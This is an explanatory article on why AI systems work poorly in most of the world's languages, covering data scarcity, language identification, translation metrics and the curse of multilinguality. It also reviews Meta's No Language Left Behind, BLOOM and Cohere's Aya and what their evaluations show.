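# Efforts to close language gaps in AI: No Language Left Behind, BLOOM, Aya, Masakhane and community-led language technology

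## Why do AI systems work badly in most languages?

The language gap in artificial intelligence is the difference in how well AI systems work from one language to another. People speak roughly 7,000 languages, but chatbots and translation programs work far better in English and a few dozen others than in the rest. In a neglected language, a system may translate badly, reply in a language the user didn't request, or fail at a task it handles easily in English. Since about 2020, companies, research collectives and networks of speakers have tried to narrow the gap with new data and models.

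AI systems work badly in most languages mainly because they have too little text in those languages to learn from. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or little labelled data (text to which people have added translations, answers or tags), regardless of how many people speak it.

### Learning from text

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts text well. The training program hides a word in a passage or cuts the passage short, has the model predict what is missing, and adjusts the parameters so that the right answer becomes slightly more likely next time. After billions of such steps, the parameters encode a good deal of grammar and fact, all of it learned from the passages. If the passages contain little Yoruba, most Yoruba words appear in them only a handful of times, and many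 constructions never appear.

*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual minimum for training a language model at a few hundred megabytes of text, and that was for a model tiny by present standards. Training repeatedly on the same text helps only up to a point; *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) found diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili as models ran through the available text many times. For many under-served languages, most of the text is religious, which prepares a model poorly for forum posts or football reports.

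*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard classification of languages by how much text is available in them. It sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes, from "The Left-Behinds" (class 0) to "The Winners" (class 5), using the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for unlabelled text.

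| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The classification is rough, since it counts each dataset as one regardless of size and its counts date from 2020. Researchers still use it, and the classes show that a language's class does not correspond to its number of speakers. Breton, with about 210,000 speakers, and Kabyle, with 5.6 million, are both in class 1. Joshi and colleagues also compare two official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, and the other with 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles.

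### Text that goes missing

Much of the text used to train today's models comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. Just 0.057% of those pages, fewer than 6 in 10,000, are in an African language, according to *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), an October post from Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria lab that has been campaigning to add African pages to the archive. The archive recognises 28 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, so the true share is presumably a little higher, with other African-language pages labelled wrongly or not at all.

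Language identification software labels each page in a web archive with its most likely language, and anyone who wants Hausa text filters the archive by those labels. If the software labels a Hausa page as Arabic, the filter will miss it.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tests how often automatic tools mislabel the language of web text. More than eighty annotators labelled real web text in languages they knew, producing a test set of 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects, although only 78 of those have a hundred lines or more. The team ran eight labelling tools on it and scored them by F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a tool misses lines in a language or wrongly assigns lines to it. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on CommonLID, counting only the languages it covers. The tools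 probably miss more on the open web, because the team had to use existing tools to find pages for the annotators, and pages that no tool recognised were unlikely to be included.

Large general-purpose models can also be used to identify which language a page is in. Data Science for Social Impact reports that they score about 24 points below specialised tools on CommonLID, but the matching figures in the *CommonLID* paper, 66.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 90.6 for GlotLID, cover only African languages, on a sample pooled from six test sets. On 76 better-supported languages, the two scored within two points of each other. The pooled sample also favours GlotLID to some degree, because it includes Bible translations, which supply most of GlotLID's training text for rarer languages. Even allowing for that, GPT-5 was weakest on the languages where labelling matters most.

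### How to score a translation, and what the scores hide

Quantifying the harm from scarce text requires a measure of quality, and most of the evidence comes from translation. For example, a person might translate a sentence as "The farmer sold her goats yesterday" and a machine might translate it as "The farmer sold her goat yesterday".

BLEU, long the usual score, counts how many of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the human reference. Here the fractions are 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3. Their geometric mean gives a BLEU of about 54 out of 100, all for one missing letter. (BLEU also docks points from translations that come out too short.)

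The variant spBLEU applies the same calculation to pieces of words. If the splitting program cuts "goats" into "goat" and "s", the machine's sentence rises to about 67. chrF compares runs of characters instead, and gives about 87. chrF++ also compares single words and word pairs. The same mistake therefore gets 54, 67 or 87 depending on the metric, so a score means little unless the reader knows which metric was used.

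The same mistake lowers the BLEU score more in Turkish. The sentence is *Çiftçi dün keçilerini sattı*, which has only four words because "her goats" is a single word, *keçilerini*. If a translation has *keçisini* ("her goat") instead, no three-word sequence matches the reference and BLEU drops to zero, even though the translation is just as good as the English one with the same mistake.

Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, conclude that BLEU can be used to compare systems only when they translate the same test set into the same target language, with words split the same way. They trained 40 systems on European Parliament proceedings and compared BLEU with a measure of how much information about the source sentence carries over into the translation. Finnish into English scored 38.2 BLEU and English into Finnish 30.5, but by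 the information measure, translating into Finnish was easier.

spBLEU removes part of the problem. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) introduced it with a single splitter, trained on text in 101 languages, because the older splitting rules break down in languages such as Burmese and Khmer that put no spaces between words. It agreed almost perfectly with carefully tailored BLEU for Hindi and Chinese (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly for Tamil (0.41). Nor does a shared splitter make languages equally long-winded, so comparing spBLEU across target languages is still risky.

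Lack of text seriously harms translation quality, as 2021 results for one mid-sized translation model show. Between pairs of languages that each had over 100 million sentences paired with English, the average spBLEU was 27.3. Between pairs that each had under 100,000, it was 1.6. A fairer comparison keeps the target languages the same. Translation into the languages with the most data scored 27.3 from other languages in that group and 9.1 from those with the least data.

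Occitan, a regional language of southern France, was an exception. It had only about 5,000 sentence pairs with English in the main public collection, compared with 123,000 for Zulu. Yet it scored over 10 in many translation directions, while most African languages rarely reached 5.

### Languages that help and languages that crowd

Occitan did well because it resembles French, Spanish and Italian, and the model was trained on plenty of text in all three. Gaining ability in one language from training on others is called cross-lingual transfer, and it is the main reason to hope that AI can work at all in a language with little text. Most African languages benefit less because their close relatives also have little text.

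Longpre and colleagues measured transfer directly for 80 pairs of languages and estimated it for many more. They trained a model half on one language and half on another, then checked how much text it needed to match a model trained on the first language alone. A shared script helped most, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from reusing the same word pieces. English was among the five most useful languages to add for 19 of 30 languages. But adding a language that improved results in another did not always work in reverse, and some combinations made results worse. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language considered.

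Conneau and colleagues coined "the curse of multilinguality" for the drop in performance when a model of fixed size shares its parameters among too many languages. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little text, but adding more made performance worse in every language. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. A wider model trained on 30 languages matched the accuracy of the original model trained on 7, but even the widest model tried could not do so with 100.

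*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) tested how adding text in other languages to a model's training data affects its performance in each of 250 languages. For high-resource languages, which have plenty of text, adding a billion tokens (word pieces) of other languages hurt performance about as much as deleting 63% of the language's own text. Low-resource languages, which have little text, tended to gain, particularly from similar languages. A company whose customers mostly write English therefore has a reason to stop adding languages early.

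How much bigger would a model need to be? Longpre and colleagues fitted a formula to their training runs:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the model's prediction error in a given language, *K* the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of text in that language; the remaining symbols are constants. They found φ = 0.11, so extra languages use up capacity, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own as others join. To serve four times as many languages without raising the error, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Together, these require about 3.8 times as much computation, only slightly less than the fourfold increase in languages.

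That may be manageable for a large company, but the formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language and leaves out the effect of repeating text. Low-resource languages have so little text that it has to be repeated. Results can also look worse on narrower tests. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) covers a single task, rewriting informal spellings in standard form. Performance fell about 40% by the time a model handled twelve languages, and about 52% when the total amount of text was capped. Adding more text reduced the drop but didn't reverse it.

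The curse looks more like a failing of current training methods than an inevitable limit. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings need grow only logarithmically with the number of languages, so each doubling of the languages adds the same fixed amount. Real models in the same paper still got worse as languages were added, by an amount that depended on data, computing power and the method of testing.

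### The gap in 2026

Current systems are much larger than the ones in these experiments and handle far more languages. *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, May 2026) provides a broad recent measurement. It tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. Several of these already have successors.

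Researchers first asked each model, in 20 different wordings, to list the languages it supports. GPT-5.4 named 187 languages at least once but only 28 every time. The researchers then had it write a sentence in each language and checked the results with GlotLID, a language identification tool, which confirmed 134 of the 187 and 25 of the 28. For Llama 4 Maverick, English was the only language that appeared in all 20 lists and passed the check.

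The next tests covered stories, practice conversations, translation and programming tasks in 203 languages, and longer writing in 141. In the longer writing, all five models answered in the requested language almost every time for class 5 languages. The rate ranged from 70% to 89% across models for class 0, and from 71% to 91% for class 1. The models were allowed to decline, but in the shorter tasks they typically attempted an answer more than 94% of the time, so a user who cannot judge the output usually gets no warning when it is wrong.

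These figures may understate how well models perform in class 0 languages. Machine translation produced the non-English prompts, and its estimated quality was worst in class 0, though that explained only a modest part of the differences. GlotLID correctly identified only 90% of known class 0 samples, so a model scoring 89% may be close to the highest score the method can register. But the figures may also overstate performance, because they cover only 14 of the 2,191 languages in Joshi's class 0, all of them already in a translation test set. They also measure only whether a model replies in the requested language, and a reply in Fon can still be nonsense.

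The translation scores are odder, and less reliable than the drop from class 5 to class 0 in the longer writing. GPT-5.4 led the five models with a chrF++ of 45.5 into English and 35.4 out of it, yet the older Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 56.8 into English in a side comparison. Added commentary may explain part of this, because chrF++ counts extra words as errors. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, introduced one translation from Acehnese, a language of Sumatra, with a remark about the language.

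Attempts to close the gap have followed four main approaches. Meta's No Language Left Behind set out to find or create translation data. BigScience set out to train a single open model, BLOOM, on many languages. Cohere's Aya collected written instructions and answers in many languages. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, let speakers of the languages lead the work.

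## How did No Language Left Behind extend translation to 200 languages, and how good is it?

No Language Left Behind (NLLB) is a translation project that Meta released in 2022. Its main model, NLLB-200, translates between any two of 202 languages, counting a language twice if people write it in two scripts. Widely available services covered about 130 at the time. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes the method at length. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2024), a shorter, peer-reviewed account in *Nature*, updates some of the results.

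### What speakers asked for

The team began by interviewing 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages for about 90 minutes each. Most were immigrants living in the United States or Europe, and 17 worked in technology, so they were not typical of the people who speak these languages. Some were glad just to see their language listed as supported, but complaints about quality came up throughout the interviews. A Bhojpuri speaker said that correcting a commercial system's translation took longer than translating by hand.

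Several interviewees brought up Wikipedia, both as a source of knowledge and as a place to write about their own culture. When choosing which languages to cover, the team considered whether each had a Wikipedia edition, and it later built a small model for Wikipedia's editors. The team left out languages without a written standard. It also left out languages with very few speakers, because it had no plan for studying the risks to those communities.

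### A test set and some clean text

FLORES-200, the project's test set, consists of 3,001 English sentences from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, with professional translations into about 200 languages. Every language has the same sentences, so researchers can score translation between any two languages. Separate reviewers checked a fifth of each translation, which passed if it scored at least 90 out of 100. The work took 119 days per language on average and 287 for the slowest.

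The team also paid translators for about 6,000 training sentences in each of 39 languages that had little good parallel text. These datasets were small, but they helped. For Balinese, Dinka, Fulfulde and Māori, small models trained on these sentences alone averaged 17.4 chrF++ to and from English, compared with 14.5 for models trained on the 10,000 to 31,000 sentence pairs already in public collections. Training on both sources raised the average to 20.5. All these scores are poor, and a usable system needs far more text.

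### Mining the web for translations

Much of the additional text came from the web, where the team searched for sentences that were translations of each other. The team first identified the language of the text with a classifier that uses runs of two to five characters. On FLORES-200 sentences in 95 languages, the classifier scored an F1 of 98.5, against 97.0 for Google's CLD3. Those sentences are clean, however, and the CommonLID tests have since shown that such scores can be much lower on real web text. After filtering, the team had 43.7 billion sentences, about half of them in English and only 9% in low-resource languages.

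The next step turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together in any language. Meta already had a program, LASER, that did this for 93 languages. Retraining it for every new language would have meant recomputing the vectors of tens of billions of sentences, so the team kept an improved version as a "teacher" and trained smaller "students" for 148 languages, known together as LASER3. Training moves a student's vector for a Tigrinya sentence, for example, towards the teacher's vector for the English translation. In a matching test, the share of Tigrinya sentences paired with the wrong English sentence fell from 92.9% to 0.9%.

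Closeness alone is a bad guide to whether two sentences are translations, because some sentences lie close to a great many others. The team therefore compared the similarity of two sentences with how similar each is to its nearest neighbours in the other language:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(m(x)+m(y)\bigr)}$$

Here *x* and *y* are the two sentences, and cos is the similarity of their vectors (at most 1). *m*(*x*) is the average similarity between *x* and the *k* sentences closest to it in the other language, and *m*(*y*) is the same average for *y*. The team set *k* to 4 and kept pairs that scored at least 1.06.

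In an invented example, a Javanese sentence and an English one have a similarity of 0.80. The four English sentences nearest to the Javanese one have similarities of 0.80, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.70, which average 0.73. The four Javanese sentences nearest to the English one have similarities of 0.80, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.70, which average 0.75. The mean of the two averages is 0.74, so the pair's score is 0.80 / 0.74 = 1.08, and the program keeps it. A second pair has a higher similarity, 0.85, but its neighbours are nearly as close, with an average of 0.83. Its score is only 1.02, so the program discards it.

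Mining produced over 1.1 billion new sentence pairs. In trial systems translating into English, the BLEU score rose from 11.1 to 31.2 for Javanese and from 1.5 to 28.5 for Sundanese. Mining helped less for languages with little text on the web. Papiamento, a Caribbean creole, and Kabuverdianu, the creole of Cape Verde, both started with fewer than 10,000 sentence pairs. The team found 28 million Papiamento sentences on the web, and the language reached a BLEU score of 40.9. It found only about 227,000 for Kabuverdianu, which reached 4.9. Tamasheq, a Berber language, had 23,000 sentences in Latin script and scored 1.2.

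### Back-translation and a model with many experts

Back-translation uses text that has no translation. For example, an earlier model translates Wolof sentences into English, and the new model trains on translating that rough English back into the original Wolof. The translation errors are only in the English input, so the new model still learns to produce Wolof from the original text.

For languages with fewer than 100,000 public sentence pairs, adding mined text raised scores for translation into English by 12.5 chrF++ points, and back-translation added another 6.1. For translation from English, the same two steps added only 4.7 and 1.9 points.

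Training one model on all this text risked the "curse of multilinguality", in which languages that share the same parameters interfere with one another. NLLB-200 addresses this with a mixture of experts. Every fourth layer contains 128 blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network sends each word piece to at most two of them. So although the model has 54.5 billion parameters, translating with it takes about as much computation as with an ordinary model of 3.3 billion. In the final layers, related languages tend to use the same experts, which reduces interference from unrelated ones.

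A model with this much capacity can memorise the few sentences it has for languages with little text. To counter this, the team randomly blanked out some of the experts' output during training. It also introduced the language pairs most prone to memorisation late in training, which in one experiment improved translation into English from the least-resourced languages by about 3 chrF++ points.

Few people can run a model of this size, so the team trained smaller ones to imitate it. On average, the model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 1.4 chrF++ points lower, and the one with about 600 million scored 3.7 points lower. Meta released the models, data and code free for non-commercial use. Cohere's Aya project later translated some of its training data with NLLB.

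### What the scores mean

The project's best-known result is a 44% gain in BLEU over the previous best system. This is a relative gain, from an average spBLEU score of 16.7 for the older system to 24.0 for NLLB-200, over about 10,000 translation directions among 101 languages. Most of those directions don't involve English, and they account for most of the 44%. The gain was 24% into English (from 33.2 to 41.2) and 28% out of English (from 26.6 to 34.0). A percentage gain also doesn't show that translations are usable, since a system that goes from 2 to 3 has improved by 50% but is still useless.

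Results on the full FLORES-200 test are more informative. The chrF++ averages below come from Costa-jussà and colleagues, who called a language low-resource if it had fewer than a million public sentence pairs with any other language. The low-resource group includes the very low-resource languages, which have fewer than 100,000 pairs.

| Direction | All | High-resource | Low-resource | Very low-resource |
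|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of English | 45.3 | 54.9 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Into English | 56.8 | 63.5 | 54.4 | 54.4 |

The second row is the better measure of the language gap because every output there is compared with the same English sentences. Scores in that row drop by about 9 points from high-resource to low-resource languages. The first row mixes scores from different target languages, which chrF++ can't compare reliably. The average score for translation between two languages other than English was 35.6. The model had not trained on the great majority of those directions, but it scored only about 4 points lower on them than on the ones it had trained on.

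NLLB-200 compared best with commercial systems when translating into English. On 102 low-resource directions that Google Translate also covered in 2022, it scored 3.3 chrF++ points higher than Google into English and 2.1 lower out of English. It also beat Google and Microsoft when translating from 11 Indian languages into English, but did worse than both in the other direction.

Human ratings come closer to measuring whether a translation is usable. Raters compared each translation with its source on a five-point scale that puts meaning ahead of fluency. A 3 is acceptable, and a 4 means that the two sentences are near-equivalent. They also rated a shared set of English sentences, so that the team could adjust for harsh and generous raters. The *Nature* article by Costa-jussà and colleagues reports an average of 4.26 over 55 directions, with 38 of them above 4 and all but a few above 3. (The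 2022 figure was 4.22 over 51 directions.)

That is a good result for the translation directions tested, but there are 40,602 in all. The sentences came from FLORES-200, so the ratings cover only news, travel and children's reference text, and clumsy wording lowered them only a little. In the 2022 ratings, translations out of English scored 4.33 and translations into English 4.09, whereas the automatic scores were higher for translations into English. The two groups contained different languages, and the into-English group had only seven, so the reversal may mean little.

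The team also checked for added toxicity, meaning insults, obscenities and other toxic words that appeared in a translation but not in its source. Using word lists for 200 languages, ranging from 36 entries to 6,078, it flagged 0.80% of translations out of English and 0.27% of those into English. Part of that difference may come from the lists, which can flag harmless words. FLORES-200 is also an easy test, because its public test portion contains only three toxic items, and informal text could produce more mistakes. Much of the added toxicity seems to come from badly matched training pairs. In an experiment on ten directions, filtering out about 30% of the pairs improved chrF++ by 5% and cut added toxicity by 5%.

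### Speakers check the test set

All the automatic scores depend on the human translations in FLORES-200 being correct. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers reread the two public portions, one for development (997 sentences) and one for final testing (1,012).

| Language | Development sentences corrected | Test sentences corrected |
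|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Xitsonga | not reviewed | 8.2% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% |

Some mistakes were spelling errors, but others changed the meaning. The Hausa text translated the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood literally, as parents who are planned. A Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean birth made the baby and the mother the same person. An isiZulu sentence about a protest moving up Whitehall translated the street's name literally.

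The reviewers suspected that much of the Hausa was machine-translated. Few sentences matched Google Translate's output exactly, but several wrong word choices did. This evidence is only suggestive, because Google's system may have since changed and the reviewers didn't try other tools.

The errors probably have little effect on NLLB's average scores in three of the four languages, because the published results use the test portion, where reviewers changed only 6% to 8% of sentences in those languages. IsiZulu is more worrying. The sentences that needed correcting can also be far off. In Hausa, the original versions of these test sentences score only 56.6 BLEU against the corrected ones, so a system that translated them perfectly would lose many points.

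*Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) had earlier reported similar problems in the Yoruba text of FLORES-101, the predecessor of FLORES-200. A linguist and native speaker examined 57% of that text and found misspellings, inconsistent spellings, unadapted loanwords and wrong tone marks. Users have also complained that four of the Arabic dialects in FLORES-200 are nearly identical to Standard Arabic. Translators produced three of the four by adapting the Standard Arabic text instead of starting from English, which may well explain the similarity.

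Researchers continue to repair and extend the test set, which now goes by the name FLORES+, according to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025).

### Machine translation on small Wikipedias

Wikipedia has a tool that gives editors a machine-translated draft of an article to correct and publish. NLLB-200 was the tool's third most used translation engine four months after its release, accounting for 3.8% of published translations. Editors deleted 0.13% of the articles made with it, the lowest rate for any engine, and it had the highest share of translations in which editors changed less than 10% of the text.

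Costa-jussà and colleagues present these figures as a sign of the model's impact. Good translations could produce such figures, but so could a small Wikipedia where hardly anyone checks the articles. Because the figures combine all languages, they don't show which explanation applies to any one language.

Unchecked errors affect more than Wikipedia's readers, because developers collect training text from the web. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledged that their own mined data probably contained machine translations. Where Wikipedia makes up much of a language's online text, a bad translation that an editor publishes there can end up in the next model's training data.

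### From 200 languages to 1,600

NLLB-200 is now four years old, and general-purpose language models have become serious rivals. Results from 2026 are mixed. NLLB was still the strongest system in a March study of Esperanto, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 beat it in every language judged in a September paper. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-5.4's average chrF++ scores were about 10 points below NLLB-200's, both into and out of English, but the two models' tests weren't identical, and added commentary may have lowered GPT-5.4's scores.

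Meta published a successor, Omnilingual MT, in March 2026. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs built on Meta's Llama 3 language model. One continues Llama's training on text in many languages. The other, like NLLB, has one part that encodes the source sentence and another that produces the translation. Versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general-purpose model with 70 billion, so a group with modest computers may do better with a small specialised system than with a large general one.

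The team reports translation for 1,600 languages, but the quality varies widely. By the team's measure, the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well" rose from about 200 to just over 400. For the rest of the 1,600, the team claims only that translation out of the language is better than trivial. Translation into a language reaches that level for about 1,200, and the NLLB-style version can produce text in only 250.

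Many models can translate from languages they can't write. When Alastruey and colleagues used existing models to translate from English into 1,560 languages, the output often bore little resemblance to the target language, even where the same models could interpret it. Omnilingual MT produced coherent text in many more languages, but a gap between interpreting and writing them remained.

NLLB's results had already shown the same pattern, with mining and back-translation improving translation into English far more than translation out of it. A model translating into English can work from the words it recognises and fill in the rest with fluent English, because it has seen so much English text. To translate into Tigrinya, it has to produce the right word, ending and spelling every time. Yet many speakers need translation out of English most. A Tigrinya speaker told NLLB's interviewers that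 poor translation limits what people in Ethiopia can get from the web even when they have a connection.

The test of 1,560 languages used translations of the Bible, one of the few texts available in so many. For many of these languages, the Bible is also the main parallel text for training, so the scores may overstate how well the system translates other texts, such as clinic leaflets. The team also built BOUQuET, a more varied test set written from scratch, but it covers only 275 languages.

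NLLB's weights (the parameters needed to run a model) are available to download, and community projects have built on them. Omnilingual MT may be harder to build on, because Meta's page for it, *Omnilingual MT* (2026), describes the leaderboard and the main test sets as freely available but doesn't mention a release of the weights.

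## What did BLOOM and Aya show about one model for many languages?

BLOOM and Aya are open language models that perform many tasks in many languages, not just translation. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM in 2022. The research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, released the first Aya model in 2024. They were an early test of whether one model can serve dozens of languages without each added language making it worse at the others.

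### Building ROOTS

BigScience began when a group of French researchers and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, won a public grant of time on a French supercomputer. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds of them contributed. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) describe in *BLOOM* how they assembled the training text, a 1.61-terabyte corpus called ROOTS.

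BLOOM's organisers started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages, then added more African and Indian ones. Any three participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide the processing. Volunteers found 252 sources, some at events run with groups such as Masakhane. Fluent speakers set the filters that removed spam and broken text. Even so, 38% of the corpus came from Common Crawl, the web archive.

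Speakers could improve the choice of text, but they couldn't make up for how little there was.

| Part of ROOTS | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485 GB | 30% |
| Chinese | 262 GB | 16% |
| French | 208 GB | 13% |
| Spanish | 175 GB | 11% |
| 13 programming languages | 175 GB | 11% |
| 21 Niger-Congo languages together | 0.43 GB | 0.03% |

Twenty-one of BLOOM's 46 natural languages (counting Chinese twice, once for each script) belong to the Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Swahili accounts for more than half of the family's training text. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, less than a short novel.

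### What BLOOM could do

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, slightly more than one pass through ROOTS. Le Scao and colleagues tested translation by showing the model one example translation and then asking it to translate a new sentence. It scored 45.6 spBLEU from French into English, 37.4 from Swahili, 35.1 from Hindi and 29.9 from Bengali, but only 4.1 from Yoruba. It scored 2.6 from English into Yoruba. A small dedicated translation model did no better with Yoruba.

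Le Scao and colleagues attribute BLOOM's failure with Yoruba to scarce data, but that can't be the whole explanation. They report fewer than 50,000 tokens each for Swahili and Yoruba, but their table of sizes lists 236 and 90 megabytes, which would be tens of millions of tokens. BLOOM also scored higher on Swahili than on Hindi, which had a hundred times as much text. Errors in the Yoruba test sentences may have lowered the score a little. BLOOM translated well from Galician, which isn't in ROOTS but closely resembles Portuguese. The list of training languages was therefore a poor guide to which languages BLOOM could use.

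Training on many languages didn't obviously damage BLOOM's English. When given one example of the task, it matched or beat OPT, Meta's English-centred model of about the same size, on a set of English tests. This is weak evidence, because both models' average results on most of those tests were close to what guessing would produce. On a broader set of English tests, BLOOM trailed OPT.

BLOOM also struggled to translate without an example to follow. It often kept writing after the translation ended, or wrote in the wrong language. With one wording of the request, adding a single example raised its Hindi-to-English score from 11.5 BLEU to 25.8. BigScience therefore made BLOOMZ by instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. The tuning data, called xP3, drew on 83 datasets in 46 languages. BLOOMZ did much better on tests of reasoning and comprehension where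 BLOOM had scored close to chance. But the instructions in xP3 were in English, even when the text they referred to was in another language.

### Speakers, templates and machine translation

Aya's organisers set out to collect instructions directly in each language. *Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) reports that over a year, 2,997 people from 110 countries wrote or corrected 204,000 requests and answers in 65 languages. This is the largest instruction dataset by native speakers, but averages only about 3,100 examples per language.

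The much larger Aya collection, with 513 million examples, relies mainly on methods that take less human work per example. One is the template, fixed wording that turns an existing dataset into requests. For instance, a contributor might take news articles with topic labels and write "What is this article about?" in Hausa, with the label as the answer. Contributors wrote templates in 74 languages. The other method is machine translation. The team used NLLB to translate 19 English datasets into 101 languages.

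The Aya team tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model from Google. mT5 was already old, and Üstün and colleagues acknowledge that newer models were stronger, but no other open model that could generate text had been trained on as many languages. The team dropped Wolof, one of the 65 languages in which people had written examples, because mT5 didn't cover it.

About 70% of the released Aya model's tuning examples came from machine-translated sources, including English answers that Cohere's Command model wrote and NLLB translated into 93 languages. Only 10% came from the native speakers' dataset, and even that meant repeating each example about 12 times. When the team raised the share to 25%, each example was repeated more than 30 times, and average results were usually the worst of the three mixtures tried. This was probably because the dataset was too small, not because the speakers' writing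 was poor.

### Did 55 more languages make the model worse?

One of the Aya experiments appears to test the curse of multilinguality directly. Üstün and colleagues compared models on four kinds of question that none of them had been tuned on. In XCOPA, the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event; in XNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another; in XStoryCloze, it picks the right ending to a story; and in XWinograd, it identifies what a pronoun refers to.

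| Model | Parameters | Languages in tuning | XCOPA | XNLI | XStoryCloze | XWinograd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | – | 50 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| BLOOMZ | 176 billion | 46 | 64.3 | 52.0 | 82.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| mT0 | 13 billion | 46 | 75.6 | 55.3 | 87.2 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| mT0x | 13 billion | 101 | 71.7 | 45.9 | 85.1 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| Aya (released) | 13 billion | 101 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 90.0 | 70.7 | 73.9 |

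mT0 and mT0x seem to show the curse at work. Both are tuned versions of mT5, mT0 on xP3 and mT0x on an extended version of it, and going from 46 languages to 101 cost 7 points. But Aya has the same base model, size and number of languages as mT0x, and it scored 8 points higher, slightly above mT0.

Üstün and colleagues conclude that the drop came more from poor data than from a lack of capacity. The extended dataset reached 101 languages largely by drawing on a few sources, mainly summaries of how-to articles, European Union laws and the FLORES-200 translations. These supplied more than half of its examples, and the model learned little from repeating them. For Aya, reviewers discarded half of the English templates and over a third of the others, and the team added a much wider range of tasks.

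The comparison supports part of this conclusion: a 13-billion-parameter model can cover 101 languages without falling below mT0 on these tests. But Aya's data was also better than mT0's, which could have hidden a drop in scores from adding 55 languages. A model tuned on Aya's data in only 46 languages might have scored well above 73.9, and the experiments didn't include one.

The comparison also varied only the number of languages used in tuning, but the curse should matter most in the earlier, much longer stage of training, where Conneau and colleagues measured it. mT5 had trained on all 101 languages in that stage, so mT0 had to share its parameters among them too. Each test covers only 6 to 15 languages, most of which have plenty of text, so the averages provide little evidence about the languages that mT0x and Aya added.

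Üstün and colleagues also see capacity as a possible limit. They tuned mT5 models of three sizes on Aya's data, and the average score rose from 45.9 with 1.2 billion parameters, which is no better than guessing, to 73.9 with 13 billion. They suspect that even the largest model is "still severely under-capacity".

But larger models did not always perform better. BLOOMZ had the same tuning data as mT0 and over 13 times as many parameters, yet scored 7 points lower. One likely reason is that mT0's base model, mT5, had trained on about a trillion tokens, nearly three times as many as BLOOM, although the two models also differ in design.

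### How good was Aya?

Aya translated better than mT0x, averaging 29.1 spBLEU into English and 19.0 out of it across 93 languages, compared with 20.2 and 14.5 for mT0x. Most of the gain appeared when the team added datasets translated by NLLB, so Aya was partly learning to imitate that model. It still fell well short of NLLB-200, which scored about 12 points higher into English and 15 higher out of it on a slightly different set of languages.

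Professional raters also compared answers to open-ended requests. They preferred Aya's answers to mT0's 77% of the time, and to mT0x's equally often. They judged only 7 of the 101 languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. The paper classifies all seven as high-resource, so the result can't show how well Aya wrote in lower-resource languages such as Igbo or Lao.

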